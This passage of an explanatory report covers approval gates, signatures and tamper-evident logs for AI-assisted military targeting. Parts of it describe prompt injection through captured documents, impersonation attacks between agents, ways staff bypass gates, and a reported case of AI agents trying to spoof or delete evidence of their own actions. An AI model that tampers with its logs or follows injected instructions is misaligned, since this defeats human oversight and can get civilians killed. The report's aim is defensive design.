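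Whether three deaths are excessive remains her judgment, and the program checks only that she has signed.

### Tying the approval to the exact recommendation

If an approval says only "building 117, yes", someone could change what "building 117" refers to. Cryptography can fix this with well-understood methods that need little computing power.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long with the widely used SHA-256 function. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. The strike director's card combines the fingerprint with her private key to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that her key signed this exact file, but can't forge her signature.

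Say the version she approves at 03:00 has a fingerprint beginning 7c1e. At 03:01 a staff officer changes the latitude by 0.0016 of a degree, which moves the aim point about 180 metres, the distance to the clinic. Before sending the order, the release service computes its fingerprint again and gets one beginning b920. Her signature covers only the 7c1e version, so the service does not send the order. Whether the officer made a slip, sabotaged the strike or fixed a real error, the new version has to go back to her for approval.

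The designers have to decide what goes into the fingerprint. If they leave out the weapon, staff can swap a small bomb for a large one under the same approval. If they include the aircraft's call sign, replacing one jet with an identical one voids the approval, and after a few needless re-approvals officers will sign without looking. A reasonable rule is to include whatever could change the decision: coordinates, label, evidence and its dates, weapon, fuze and estimate. A moving target's coordinates change every second, so for a vehicle the approving officer would instead approve one tracked object and the stretch of road on which the aircraft may attack it.

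A signature doesn't prove that she read the file, or even that her screen displayed it correctly. A faulty or hacked screen could show her one map while her card signs another. A small separate device that displays the coordinates, weapon and estimate before she enters her PIN would make this much harder.

### Second signatures, stops and bypasses

For more serious cases, the release service can require two valid signatures on the same fingerprint. If each officer alone would catch half of all bad recommendations and they judge independently, only a quarter get past both. But if the second officer signs because the first one did, half still get through and the approval takes longer. The second officer should therefore review the file before seeing the first officer's answer.

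Companies protect fairly ordinary things this way. *Multi-party Approval*, a guide from the data company Snowflake, describes a system that intercepts a protected command, such as a change to security settings, and requires the user to send approvers a justification. Ripple, a payments company, automatically rejects a request if too few approvers respond in time. It recommends requiring a majority rather than everyone, since people are sometimes unavailable. A headquarters could likewise require approval from any two of three named colonels.

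Two signatures don't help if one person controls both, so the system has to enforce a separation of duties. Oracle's *Assign Reviewers and Approve Role Requests* gives the simplest version, that you can't approve your own request. For a strike, the officer who nominated the building shouldn't be able to sign as approver. The administrator who edits the roster of strike directors shouldn't be able to either, because anyone who can add a name to the roster can create an approver. Changes to the roster and to the gate's rules therefore need two signatures as well.

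Before accepting a stop, the release service should check only that the sender is working on the strike. Without that check, an enemy who got onto the network could halt every attack. Restarting the strike requires a new signature from the task force commander, who has the right to overrule a stop.

An approval gate can only block an order that hasn't been sent. If the drone operator sees children ten seconds after the order goes out, a cancellation has to reach the crew before they release the bomb. Some weapons can receive messages in flight, and designers could make these turn away unless they receive a permission signal every few seconds, but an enemy could then defeat the attack by jamming the signal.

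The gate also needs an emergency bypass. Without one, if a server fails while a company of soldiers is under fire, the staff will send orders by radio, where nothing checks them. With a bypass, the officer gives her reason in one line, the service writes the record before it sends the order, and the next headquarters gets an alert immediately. The bypass could replace a missing second signature or an unreachable reviewer, but it should never allow a strike on a site on the no-strike list. Somebody has to review every use the next day. If the share of strikes that use the bypass rises from one in 50 in the first week to one in five by the fourth, the staff no longer treat the gate as the normal route.

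### The locks on nuclear weapons

The best precedent for enforcing authority through hardware dates from the early 1960s, when the United States kept nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. President Kennedy halted further deliveries until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks, according to the National Security Archive. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

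*Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) describes the permissive action link (PAL) as a cryptographic combination lock on nuclear weapons. It is meant to prevent unauthorized use by enemies, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, who were the original concern. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, two different codes must be entered at about the same time, so no single person can arm the weapon.

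PALs and the two-person rule are both part of what a 1996 Department of Defense manual called "use control", along with procedures, security and other safety rules. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. The Department of Defense requires that both be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. A later Department of Defense directive bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access, which covers vulnerabilities that could be used to defeat the protections, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon.

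Much of this also applies to conventional weapons. A check on the weapon itself is harder to avoid than one in the paperwork, the second person has to understand the task, and someone should write the exceptions down in advance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's original objection, that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, applies too. Nuclear planners still measure readiness. *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) cites an American instruction that defines a probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out. Testers of a conventional gate should likewise count the valid orders it blocks, as well as the invalid ones it lets through.

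Conventional weapons differ considerably from nuclear ones, though. Two signatures for each of the 13,000 targets of Epic Fury would have meant 26,000 signatures in 38 days, or about 28 an hour, from people with other work to do. Ordinary bombs have no coded locks, and adding them would mean getting codes to thousands of crews. A conventional gate that wrongly stays shut would also do more harm from day to day, because it may leave soldiers without air support, whereas a nuclear weapon is almost always supposed to stay locked.

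The purpose also differs. According to the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook, the nuclear programmes aim to prevent accidents and inadvertent or unauthorised use. With AI recommendations, the more likely danger is that the right officer approves the wrong building. A PAL opens for the correct codes whatever the target. A signature on a fingerprint at least ties the officer's approval to one building, although she can still be wrong about it.

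### Two designs from 2026

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a six-layer architecture in which the models are replaceable and the state owns everything that controls them. The first layer takes in data and records where it came from. The second contains the models, which may come from any vendor. The third, under state control, routes tasks between models and escalates cases. The fourth applies policy limits and calls for human review, and the fifth blocks consequential actions that lack a designated approval. The sixth keeps logs and lets operators return to an earlier version.

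In their view, having a person somewhere in the chain isn't enough to preserve human authority. Staff must be able to reject a model's output without disrupting the workflow, and to see which model, version, data and rules produced it. The system must automatically send ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level, and the output must not be able to trigger force by itself.

Wei and Shu worry mainly about the supplier. A company can build refusals into its model, change the model in an update, or withdraw it. It can also leave the military unable to reconstruct why the model refused something. Wei and Shu suggest asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification, which is a sensible question after the dispute over Claude. They also note that a system that shuts down safely when a model is missing is still brittle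 if nothing can replace the model.

The argument has a gap where Maven is concerned. Replacing Claude with another model would leave the approval workflow in software that Palantir built. For the state to own the control functions in a useful sense, it would need to hold the signing keys, control the rules and be able to inspect the release service, whoever wrote the code. The paper doesn't settle how to do this. It is conceptual, it reports no experiments, and it withholds the internal mechanisms as trade secrets. (The design is a public version of something called the Energetic Paradigm, and Shu's institute has the same name.)

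The Brazilian design is more specific about AI agents, which are models that plan a series of steps and use software tools to carry them out. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), a coordinating agent breaks an officer's request into parts and passes them to specialised agents, each with a limited set of tools and data. Any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems must first pass a human-approval gate.

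The agents have less freedom when the stakes are higher. In administrative work, they can query and combine non-sensitive data fairly freely. At the operational level, they can propose courses of action for the commander's approval, and at the tactical level they can only alert and suggest. The design does not allow any autonomous attack.

Braga and colleagues haven't built a prototype, but they propose testing one in a simulated exercise. They would measure how often humans override the agents, how long an approval takes at the gate, and how often attackers succeed in manipulating the agents. The first two measures need careful interpretation. For example, an override rate of 1 per cent could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that nobody is checking them.

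### What Palantir's documents describe

Palantir's public documentation describes many of the parts of an approval gate. This is the company's own account of what customers can switch on, and it doesn't show how any armed force has set up its system.

Palantir's brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) describes a board on which targets move from column to column as work on them advances. An "Approvals" setting determines which approvals staff need before acting on sensitive targets or in sensitive contexts. Users see only the stages their permissions cover, so an imagery analyst might see only "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". The software lists changes to each target and can warn about ageing intelligence.

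The brochure also says that users can "dynamically change the loop" when the facts no longer fit the initial assumptions. This flexibility is useful in a war, but the brochure doesn't explain who may use it. If the officer who wants the strike can remove the approval step, the system doesn't enforce approval.

Palantir's *Submission criteria* describes the feature closest to a gate. An action goes through only if every condition holds when a user submits it. In Palantir's example, an airline lets a user assign an aircraft to a flight only if the user belongs to the flight controllers' group and the aircraft is in service. A force could similarly require membership of the strike directors' group and an image less than 90 days old. If any condition fails, side effects such as messages to other systems don't happen either. Palantir also recommends a setting that blocks edits by any route except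 these governed actions. A force would need to confirm that this protection covers targets, because Palantir's interface for other programs has commands for creating a target and setting its column.

Palantir's *AIP Logic integration with Automate* explains that a customer can let an AI function's changes take effect automatically or hold them as proposals for a human. The company advises holding anything consequential or ambiguous. But open proposals stay visible for only 24 hours, and only to the person who created the automation. That would suit a strike cell badly, because an officer coming on shift needs to see what her predecessor left open.

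Palantir's *Checkpoints* describes a prompt that interrupts users and requires them to enter a reason, which the software stores with the time, the user and the data involved. Palantir's *Checkpoint types* lists downloads, logins, changes of access and similar actions, but not the approval of a target. Administrators can exempt any number of users and groups, according to Palantir's *Configure checkpoints*.

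Palantir's *Approvals* describes a related application that handles requests for access and for changes to the platform, so it can govern who joins a group such as the strike directors. Palantir's *Review a request* notes that inviting someone to review a request doesn't give that person permission to approve it, which is the right design. However, if the requester leaves out a required justification, an eligible reviewer can fill it in on the requester's behalf. That may be harmless for folder access, but for a strike it would record one officer's reasoning as another's.

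Palantir's published data model has similar strengths and gaps. *Engagement* defines an engagement as something to carry out "once the target has been authorized for action". *Target* records the proposed solutions separately from the selected one, so an investigator could see when an officer departed from the software's suggestion. But its published properties include no field for the approver, and *Targeting Area* makes the link to a target engagement authority optional. Customers may well add such fields. The brochure and the guides to submission criteria, checkpoints and approvals don't mention a signature that ties an approval to a specific version of a target.

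Local staff may assemble some of these parts themselves. The USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team's *TM 30 ADVANCED BUILDER* (2026), a Maven manual, lists designing a multi-step action with approval routing among its tasks. The manual is marked as an unofficial draft and its origin is uncertain, but if it reflects real practice, two headquarters using the same software could have very different approval gates.

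The customer also chooses how far to automate. Palantir's Polly Scully told Rozouvan that the system can adapt to how much a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. In one example from the company, the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. The pilot could refuse, but would have little basis for doing so beyond what the message contains, so in such a chain the approval given before the message is sent matters more than the pilot's confirmation.

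### When the link fails

A drone can carry an approval with it in case it loses contact and can't request one. Before take-off or while the link still works, the release service sends it a signed order, and the onboard computer checks the signature, area and expiry time without needing the link. If the strike director withdraws the approval after the link fails, the withdrawal won't reach the drone. If the link fails ten minutes before the approval expires, the drone could act on a withdrawn approval for nearly ten minutes, so forces that expect jamming should give these approvals short expiry times. A drone out of contact should also have no way to take on a new target.

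### When AI agents talk to each other

According to NDTV, the Pentagon's digital chief, Cameron Stanley, said in June 2026 that the department was building "an interoperable network of AI agents", with human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. A network adds a new way to fake that judgment, because one agent can send another a false message that a human has approved.

Signatures protect fairly well against forged approvals. An agent can pass on the strike director's signature but can't produce one, and the release service ignores any approval not signed with a human's key. Each agent also needs its own key, so that an impostor can't join the conversation. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on communicating agents, including impersonation, succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time when the systems lacked adequate safeguards.

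A gate is much weaker against poisoned evidence. An enemy could hide an instruction in a captured document, for instance to label a certain address a headquarters. An agent that reads the document might follow the instruction. The strike director would then receive a recommendation with a plausible chain of sources, and it would pass every check at the gate. Keeping outside material separate from commands, as the Brazilian design recommends, makes this attack harder, but the director still needs a source that the agents didn't supply.

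Agents can also do damage through small steps that look harmless individually, such as moving a drone off a street or updating a map layer. AWS advises sorting an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it must report and those that need approval, based on their impact and how easy they are to reverse. By that test, moving the only drone away from the building at 02:55 should need approval, even though it doesn't involve firing a weapon.

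### Approving limits in advance

If AI initiates actions while humans monitor, as the April 2026 targeting doctrine envisages, the strike director can't sign each recommendation. She signs a set of limits instead and gets a short period in which to veto each attack. An invented approval might look like this:

| Limit | What she signs | What the system must check |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A valley 4 km by 3 km, minus no-strike sites and a margin around them | The aim point against the map |
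| Time | 03:00 to 05:00 | The clock |
| Target type | Rocket launchers that sensors have just seen firing | The model's label |
| Number | Four attacks | A counter |
| Veto period | 60 seconds after each notice | Whether anyone has pressed stop |

The system can measure the area, time and number directly, but it relies on the model's own label to check whether the model has stayed within its limits on target type. The definition of the target type should therefore depend on something that other sensors can confirm, such as a launch they have just detected. A command post in a city building near a clinic would be a bad candidate for this kind of approval.

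The system also must not widen the definition while operating. The Naval Postgraduate School's *simpleType dadmRiskElementNames* includes a checklist that covers whether users can set a system in advance so that it can't develop its own criteria for selecting targets, and whether lethal functions can stay off in peacetime until a verifiable message arrives from an accountable authority.

The cap on attacks limits the total damage from a mistaken label. If the label is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, four attacks carry about an 8 per cent chance of at least one wrong target, and a hundred carry about 87 per cent. The cap is harder to enforce when drones lose contact with each other, since two drones that each hold permission for four attacks could make eight. The release service has to divide the allowance beforehand, say two attacks for each drone, even though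 one may return with some of its allowance unused.

A veto period is useful only if the operator has time to review each notice. Suppose she needs 20 seconds per notice, and five arrive at once, each with a 60-second veto period. She can review only three in time, so the other two attacks go ahead without her review. The system could hold back the extra notices until she is free. Or it could start the clock only when she opens a notice, so an unopened notice would never lead to an attack. The second option restores much of the protection of having a human in the loop, but also much of the delay that the new mode was supposed to remove.

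Her advance approval proves that a named person with authority accepted these limits at a certain time. If the checks work, it also proves that the attacks stayed within the approved area, hours and number. It doesn't prove that she or anyone else looked at a particular launcher, identified it or weighed the harm to the people beside it. A veto period that runs out doesn't prove that somebody watched and agreed, because the record would be the same if nobody had been there. The longer the approval runs, the less her original judgment covers, since a valley that is empty at 03:00 may have farmers in it by 04:45.

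Supporters of advance approval have a good argument for using it against launchers in an empty valley, since a launcher may drive off within minutes of firing, leaving no time for a human to examine each one. The argument doesn't apply to targets that stay where they are, but forces will be tempted to use advance approval for those too because it is convenient.

### Ways around the gate

The basic weakness of every gate is that people can attack without going through it. A colonel can radio coordinates to a pilot, who can then drop the bomb. Forces can't ban spoken orders, because sometimes no other orders get through. But they can require the crew to read each spoken order back and someone to log it in the system as a bypass within minutes.

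Shared logins are probably a more common problem. If logging out and in takes two minutes, the first officer on shift will leave her card in the reader and everyone will work under her name. Her signature will then prove only that someone used her card. A login that takes three seconds and a screen that locks when the card is removed help more than punishment.

The last route around the gate is copying, where someone reads the coordinates off the screen and types them into an artillery computer or a partner's network that has no gate. The signature isn't copied with the coordinates, so the guns can fire on a target that the strike director rejected. The best remedy is to make the receiving system require the original signature, which takes the partner's cooperation and, for older equipment, new hardware.

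Where that isn't possible, a headquarters can at least compare the number of strikes its forces carried out with the number the release service let through. If its forces carried out 14 strikes in an hour and the service released 12, two strikes bypassed it, and someone should find out who ordered them.

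## Recording the decision and protecting the record

Investigators need a decision record to find out who ordered a strike or why an officer approved it. They may read it months later, so it should contain enough detail to answer questions that nobody anticipated at the time. By then, the officer who made the decision or the staff who run the server may want to alter the record, so it must also be protected from them.

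### The record for the building

Suppose the strike director approves the attack after the drone's picture arrives, and the bomb falls just before 03:02. With invented names and numbers, a full record might look like this:

| Field | Question it helps answer later | Entry for the building |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation as displayed | What could the approver see? | Saved screen and text: "Building 117, probable command post, strike recommended." Image age visible only after opening a second tab |
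| Model version | Which software proposed this, and what else did it propose? | Partner's model 4.2; date of last update unknown |
| Source data and dates | Was the evidence current, and did the sources overlap? | Satellite image, 14 months old; partner's summary, underlying files closed to own staff; drone image, 02:58 |
| Confidence | How certain did the model appear? | 0.94; no calibration test on file for this city |
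| Warnings | What should have raised doubts? | Image over 90 days old (closed at 02:58); partner's data not inspected (open); model update undated (open) |
| Approver and delegation | Who decided, and under what authority? | Col. R. Hale, strike director; task force order 14, paragraph 3: command posts in this district, estimate up to five, until 08:00 |
| Advice received | Who objected, and what facts did they have? | Reviewer: new image supports the label without the model. Legal adviser: lawful on the facts in version 4. Aircraft's owner: consents |
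| Response | What did the approver do with the recommendation? | Approved version 4 (fingerprint 7c1e...) after staff moved the aim point 12 metres; two warnings open |
| Reasons | Why? | "Antennas and army vehicles at 02:58, no sign of a family. Post directs rocket fire. Three expected deaths not excessive." |
| Times | What did each person know at each moment? | Proposed 02:47:10; reviewer opened file 02:49:50; new image 02:58:05; legal advice 02:59:20; approved 03:00:05 |
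| Order issued | Did the order match the approval? | Sent to the aircraft 03:00:08, same fingerprint |
| Action taken | Did the crew carry out that order? | One bomb released 03:01:20 on the ordered aim point |
| Result | Were the label and the estimate right? | 03:09: building collapsed, no visible damage to the clinic. Civilian deaths not yet known |

Three of these entries record that something was unknown, and the form has to allow that answer. If it requires a date for the last model update, a busy officer will invent one. "Not yet known" must also stay in the last row until someone has checked, because a spreadsheet could later count a blank as zero, which would make the estimates look better than they were.

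The approver's name is of little use without the delegation. If the record shows only that Colonel Hale approved, an investigator has to work out from old orders and duty rosters whether she had the authority to do so. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical authorisation to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. Hale's card likewise can identify her but can't show what the task force order allowed her to do.

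The order and the action need separate entries because a crew may drop a different bomb, aim elsewhere or not attack at all. If the record stops at the order, the crew will appear to have done exactly what headquarters ordered.

Recorded times are only as accurate as the clocks that produce them. Suppose the crew releases the bomb at 03:01:20 and the drone operator calls a stop ten seconds later, but his console runs 20 seconds slow and stamps the call 03:01:10. An investigator would conclude that the crew ignored him. The record should state when each clock was last synchronised and with what.

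Other lists of fields are shorter or have a different purpose. Wei and Shu would log the prompts given to the model and the rules each case triggered, which helps engineers find out why a system behaved as it did. The Cove suggests a review record after each AI-derived strike that names the model, its confidence, the evidence people used to verify the target and any flag on the training data. Units would send these records to a formation headquarters, which could compare many strikes. But the record doesn't include the approver, so it would be more useful to lessons-learned staff than to an investigator.

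### What "approved" hides

Many systems reduce the response to a single field. At least six different events could lie behind it:

- **Accepted unchanged.** The strike director signs the model's proposal as it arrived.
- **Accepted after edits.** Staff move the aim point or change the weapon before she signs.
- **Rejected.** She decides against the attack.
- **Acted on against a warning.** She approves while the software still shows an open warning, such as a no-strike zone or an old image.
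- **Overruled by a superior.** She rejects the attack at 02:53 and the task force commander orders it at 02:57, or she approves it and he cancels.
- **Lapsed.** Nobody answers by 03:02.

A yes-or-no field would show "approved" for a proposal accepted unchanged, a heavily edited one, and an attack approved despite a warning. It would show "not approved" whether an officer examined the building and refused or nobody opened the file. If a cell approved 150 attacks in a week, 10 of them with a warning unresolved, a reviewer with time to read 10 files would want to read those 10, but would have to open all 150 to find them.

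The six events can overlap. The approval of the invented building, for example, came after edits and while two warnings were open. A single menu with six choices would force the officer to leave something out, so the record needs separate fields for the answer, the changes and the open warnings. The changes field should show the old value beside the new one, since "edited" alone could mean a corrected spelling or a different house.

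When a superior overrules someone, the system must keep both decisions. If a commander's approval at 02:57 replaces an officer's rejection at 02:53, the record shows a strike that nobody opposed. When a recommendation lapses because nobody acted on it, the software has to record the lapse automatically. It should also record whether anyone had opened the recommendation, so that reviewers can distinguish an officer who ran out of time from one who never knew about it.

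### Keeping what the language model wrote

If a language model summarised the intelligence on the building, the record has to contain that summary word for word, because running the saved prompt again later may produce a different one.

A language model writes by choosing each next word, or piece of a word, from a list of likely ones, and most systems make this choice partly at random. One different word early on can lead to a different paragraph. Engineers can turn off this randomness, but small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can still change which word is chosen when two are almost equally likely. The supplier may also have updated the model since the original output, and the library of reports it searched will have changed too.

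A difference between the original summary and a rerun could decide who gets the blame. Suppose the summary at 02:47 mentioned only reports of a headquarters, and a rerun a month later adds that one source saw children at the address. An investigator with only the rerun would conclude that the strike director ignored the children. An investigator who also had the original text would ask why the model left them out. Reruns can help answer that question if the staff saved the prompt, the retrieved reports, the model version and its settings, because engineers can then run the case 100 times and count how many of the summaries mention the children.

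The saved screen matters for the same reason, since a map layer may have covered the image's date on the display even though the date was in the database. A headquarters can easily store these screens. At Maven's claimed rate of a thousand recommendations an hour, saving a one-megabyte screen for each would produce 24,000 screens a day, or 24 gigabytes. That is far too much to send over a weak radio link, so a forward unit has to store its screens and send them later.

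### Reasons, and the time they take

The software can fill in most of the fields from the model, the officer's card, the duty roster and the clock. People have to supply the advice, the response and the reasons. Designers disagree about whether an officer should give reasons by picking a code from a list, such as "image too old", or by writing a sentence.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of codes and written sentences for recording strike decisions, so the case for each rests on how people usually fill in forms. Codes are quick to enter and an analyst can count them, but a tired officer can pick the top item every time. If a third of the answers are "other", the list is missing something. A written sentence can record a fact that nobody foresaw, but people soon learn to type "valid target" and move on.

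The codes and the written sentence also have different readers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseers who correct single outputs in real time, those who watch for patterns across many cases, and those who enforce rules and contracts. Someone examining one strike needs the written sentence, while developers looking for patterns need the codes to see, for example, that officers rejected 40 recommendations this week because of old images.

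Writing a sentence to record a decision takes perhaps 20 seconds. At Epic Fury's pace of about 14 targets an hour, the whole force would spend under five minutes an hour typing. At a thousand recommendations an hour, typing would take about five and a half person-hours every hour, while entering a two-second code for each recommendation would take 33 minutes.

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), a civilian design for cybersecurity teams, saves time by requiring less oversight of lower-stakes actions. Its AI agents sort and summarise alerts without approval, an analyst countersigns medium-impact actions, and only severe or hard-to-reverse actions need a named approver and a written justification. Every strike would belong in that last group, so a military version would save time on the many recommendations that stop short of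 an attack, such as a proposal to watch a building for another day.

A sensible rule is that officers enter a reason code for every decision and add a sentence when they decide for or against an attack. If only one of those two decisions required a sentence, officers would have a reason to choose the other because it is quicker to record. Officers could dictate the sentence, provided that the system keeps the audio as well as the transcript, because speech recognition can miss a word such as "not". If someone adds a reason after learning the result, such as whether a building held soldiers, it should appear as a later entry with its own time, because that knowledge might change how they explain the decision.

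### Read-backs, flags and forced clicks

The Cove article proposes recording a decision out loud. The operator gives the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag for where the data came from in a single statement. The commander acknowledges each of the four by name before authorising the strike. For the invented building, the operator might say, "Strike building 117, point nine four, partner model four-two, partner-provided." When time is very short, the commander signs a checklist with the same four items.

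Saying and repeating this takes around 15 seconds, a sixth of the 90 seconds available in the scenario. It lets everyone in the room hear what the commander is relying on, so a colleague who knows better can object. A voice recorder also creates a record separate from the targeting software's log, which is valuable if somebody later doubts that log. However, both officers could complete the exchange correctly without mentioning that the satellite image was 14 months old, so the date of the newest source would be a useful fifth item.

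Each unit would decide who may raise the data flag. The decision record should also show who removed a flag and why, because a flag removed at the last minute deserves more scrutiny than one left in place. If a coalition gets all its recommendations from one partner's model, every recommendation will carry the partner flag and people will stop noticing it. But if a batch of the partner's maps later turns out to be wrong, staff can still use the flag to search for every decision that relied on it.

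Another approach is to make the officer acknowledge each warning. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes three imagined missions. In one, a submarine's software can't determine whether a vessel is civilian or military. The paper illustrates this with a real photograph of a whaling ship, which a classifier scored as 28 per cent "training ship" and 20 per cent "patrol boat". A warning covers the screen until the officer clicks a button, and the software logs the click. A heatmap then shows that the harpoon led to the misclassification. In another mission, a red overlay blinks over an approaching vehicle until the officer guarding a camp clicks on it, and the software logs that click too.

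The white paper treats these clicks as evidence that the officer was aware of the new information. They prove that the software presented a warning and that someone responded, so the officer can't easily claim later that it never appeared. But people sometimes click just to clear a warning. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that a logged confirmation doesn't show what the person understood. The click is stronger evidence if the record also keeps the panel that the officer was looking at.

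In the same design, an officer may postpone a decision, override the software or act before it has recommended anything, for instance after a radio call from a scout. The record therefore has to accept an action with no recommendation attached. If every entry must start with the software's recommendation and an officer acts first, the record will either omit the action or make it look as though the officer followed advice that arrived afterwards.

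### What Europe asks of civilian systems

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, but it is a useful comparison because it turns some of these ideas into law. High-risk systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

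The act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely by face or other biometric data. Article 12(3), in the copy published by the data-protection firm DATUREX, requires their logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. People overseeing high-risk systems in general must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

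So an organisation that acts on a face match will have to log who checked it. None of the military rules compared earlier clearly requires the same of a force that bombs a building on a model's recommendation. But the European text leaves gaps that a military version should fill. Article 14 guarantees the power to override but doesn't require a record of its use, and Article 12(3) requires logging the verifier's identity but not their reasons. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, such as that a person approved every strike.

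### Chaining the entries together

The approval gate's limits on each account also determine who may write what in the log. Nobody can change an existing entry, so a correction must be a new entry alongside the old one. The people who administer the log should work outside the strike cell, and the system should log everyone who reads a record, because a sudden interest in one building can be informative.

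The record must be protected from the software as well as the staff, because any log is unsafe if the agents it describes can access it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) notes that the independent investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete the evidence in the agents' transcripts.

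Access rules fail if someone with full control of the server ignores them. A hash chain makes tampering visible by using the same kind of fingerprint that ties an approval to one version of a target. Each entry's fingerprint covers the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data end to end. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, each entry also carries a sequence number, so the checking program can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one.

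Suppose entry 501 holds the proposal for the building and entry 502 the reviewer's decision. The next day, someone changes "14 months" to "4 months" in entry 501. Its fingerprint no longer matches the one that went into entry 502, and the check fails at that point. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute the fingerprints of entry 501 and every entry after it.

But a computer can do that for a whole day's entries in less than a minute. If the forger controls the entire log, the new chain will pass every test. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges this, and its remedy is to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to storage that the log's owner can't alter. Anyone who later compares that copy with the rewritten chain will see they differ.

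Deleting the end of a log is even easier than rewriting the middle. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, uses a chain check that accepts a shortened or empty log as valid. With such a check, a unit could delete everything after 02:46 and its chain would still pass. A copy of the 03:05 fingerprint stored outside the unit would show that entries were missing.

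Inconsistent formatting can also defeat the whole scheme. If one system writes the confidence as 0.94 and another as 0.940, the same entry gets two different hashes and looks forged. Brömme therefore converts entries to a standard format before hashing, with fixed rules for field order, times and attachments.

### Proving one record among 24,000

A chain is inefficient when an outsider needs only one record. To confirm that the building's entry belongs to the day's chain, an investigator may need the fingerprint of every later entry. If the entry is the first of 24,000 and each fingerprint is 32 bytes, those fingerprints total about 768,000 bytes.

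A Merkle tree reduces this considerably. The computer pairs the day's 24,000 fingerprints and hashes each pair into a new fingerprint, which leaves 12,000. It pairs and hashes those to get 6,000, and continues until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. This takes 15 rounds, because 24,000 is more than 2^14 (16,384) but less than 2^15 (32,768).

To prove that the building's record is in the tree, the headquarters sends the investigator the record and its partner fingerprint from each round. The investigator hashes the record, combines the result with each partner in turn, and should arrive at the root after 15 steps. The 15 fingerprints are 32 bytes each, so the proof is 480 bytes and would fit in a few text messages. If the number of records doubled to 48,000, the proof would grow by only one fingerprint.

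The investigator also has to know that the root is genuine and when it existed. In *Mandato* (2026), another design for supervising AI agents, an outside service signs the root of each batch together with the time, following RFC 3161, an internet standard for trusted timestamps. The service never sees the records. A forger would need its private key to backdate a new root.

A timestamp proves that the records existed by the time on it, but not when somebody wrote them. If the headquarters sealed its batches every hour on the hour, an approval signed at 03:00:05 would not be sealed until 04:00, and for almost an hour somebody could replace it without leaving a trace. Brömme suggests batching routine events and sealing important ones immediately. For a strike, the service should seal the approval before the order goes out if the link allows, and otherwise within seconds.

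Brömme prefers to put the fingerprints on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep, but accepts that a timestamping service could do the same job under different assumptions about whom to trust. If an armed force posts a fingerprint to a public ledger for each strike, an enemy can count the postings and see when the pace of strikes increases. The force can hide this by posting one root at fixed intervals, including on quiet nights.

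### Units out of contact

A unit that loses its link for two days keeps its own chain without an outside witness during that time. Brömme suggests append-only local storage, which accepts new entries but no changes to existing ones. This prevents casual editing, but it doesn't stop a technician who can replace the whole device.

The unit can shorten the unprotected period by leaving its latest fingerprint with headquarters before it departs and sending a new one whenever it gets a few seconds of contact. Each fingerprint is only 32 bytes, so almost any radio can send it. Two units that meet in the field can exchange fingerprints, after which neither can rewrite its earlier entries without the other's copy revealing the change. When the link returns, headquarters should keep each unit's chain as it is and not merge the entries into one sequence, because clocks that have drifted apart for two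 days can't be used to establish the precise order of events.

### Secrecy, retention and custody

Secrecy is the usual objection to keeping copies elsewhere, because a strike record may reveal a spy, a satellite's capabilities or a partner's methods. But a fingerprint of the record reveals almost nothing, so it can leave a classified network even if the record can't. Designers should mix a random number into each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could hash "approved" and "rejected" and see which one matches. If the system hashes each field separately, an investigator can see the approver, the times and the warnings but not the source, and can still confirm that nobody changed the disclosed fields. *Mandato* uses a similar method for sensitive values, so that an operator can disclose them later.

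Fingerprints can't restore lost records, however. If a missile destroys the headquarters, the fingerprints stored elsewhere will prove that 24,000 records existed but not show what they contained. At least one encrypted copy of the records themselves should therefore be kept at another site, under another command.

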